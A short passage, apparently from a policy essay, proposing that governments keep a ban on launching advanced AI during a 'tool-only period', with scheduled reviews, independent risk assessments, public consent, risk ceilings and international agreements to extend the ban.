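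The most promising rule for a tool-only period is to set a series of review dates. At each review, the ban would continue unless independent assessors found that launch risk was below an agreed ceiling and the public consented. A lasting rise in background risk would bring the next review forward, but governments would not change the ban during an acute crisis. Once they lifted the ban, monthly and total risk ceilings would apply to each stage of development.

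Governments would also have to decide beforehand whether to break the deadline or launch at a risk above the ceiling if safety research were too slow. To delay the launch, they would need an agreement strong enough to extend the ban, because a single country could wait only about a year before its rivals caught up.
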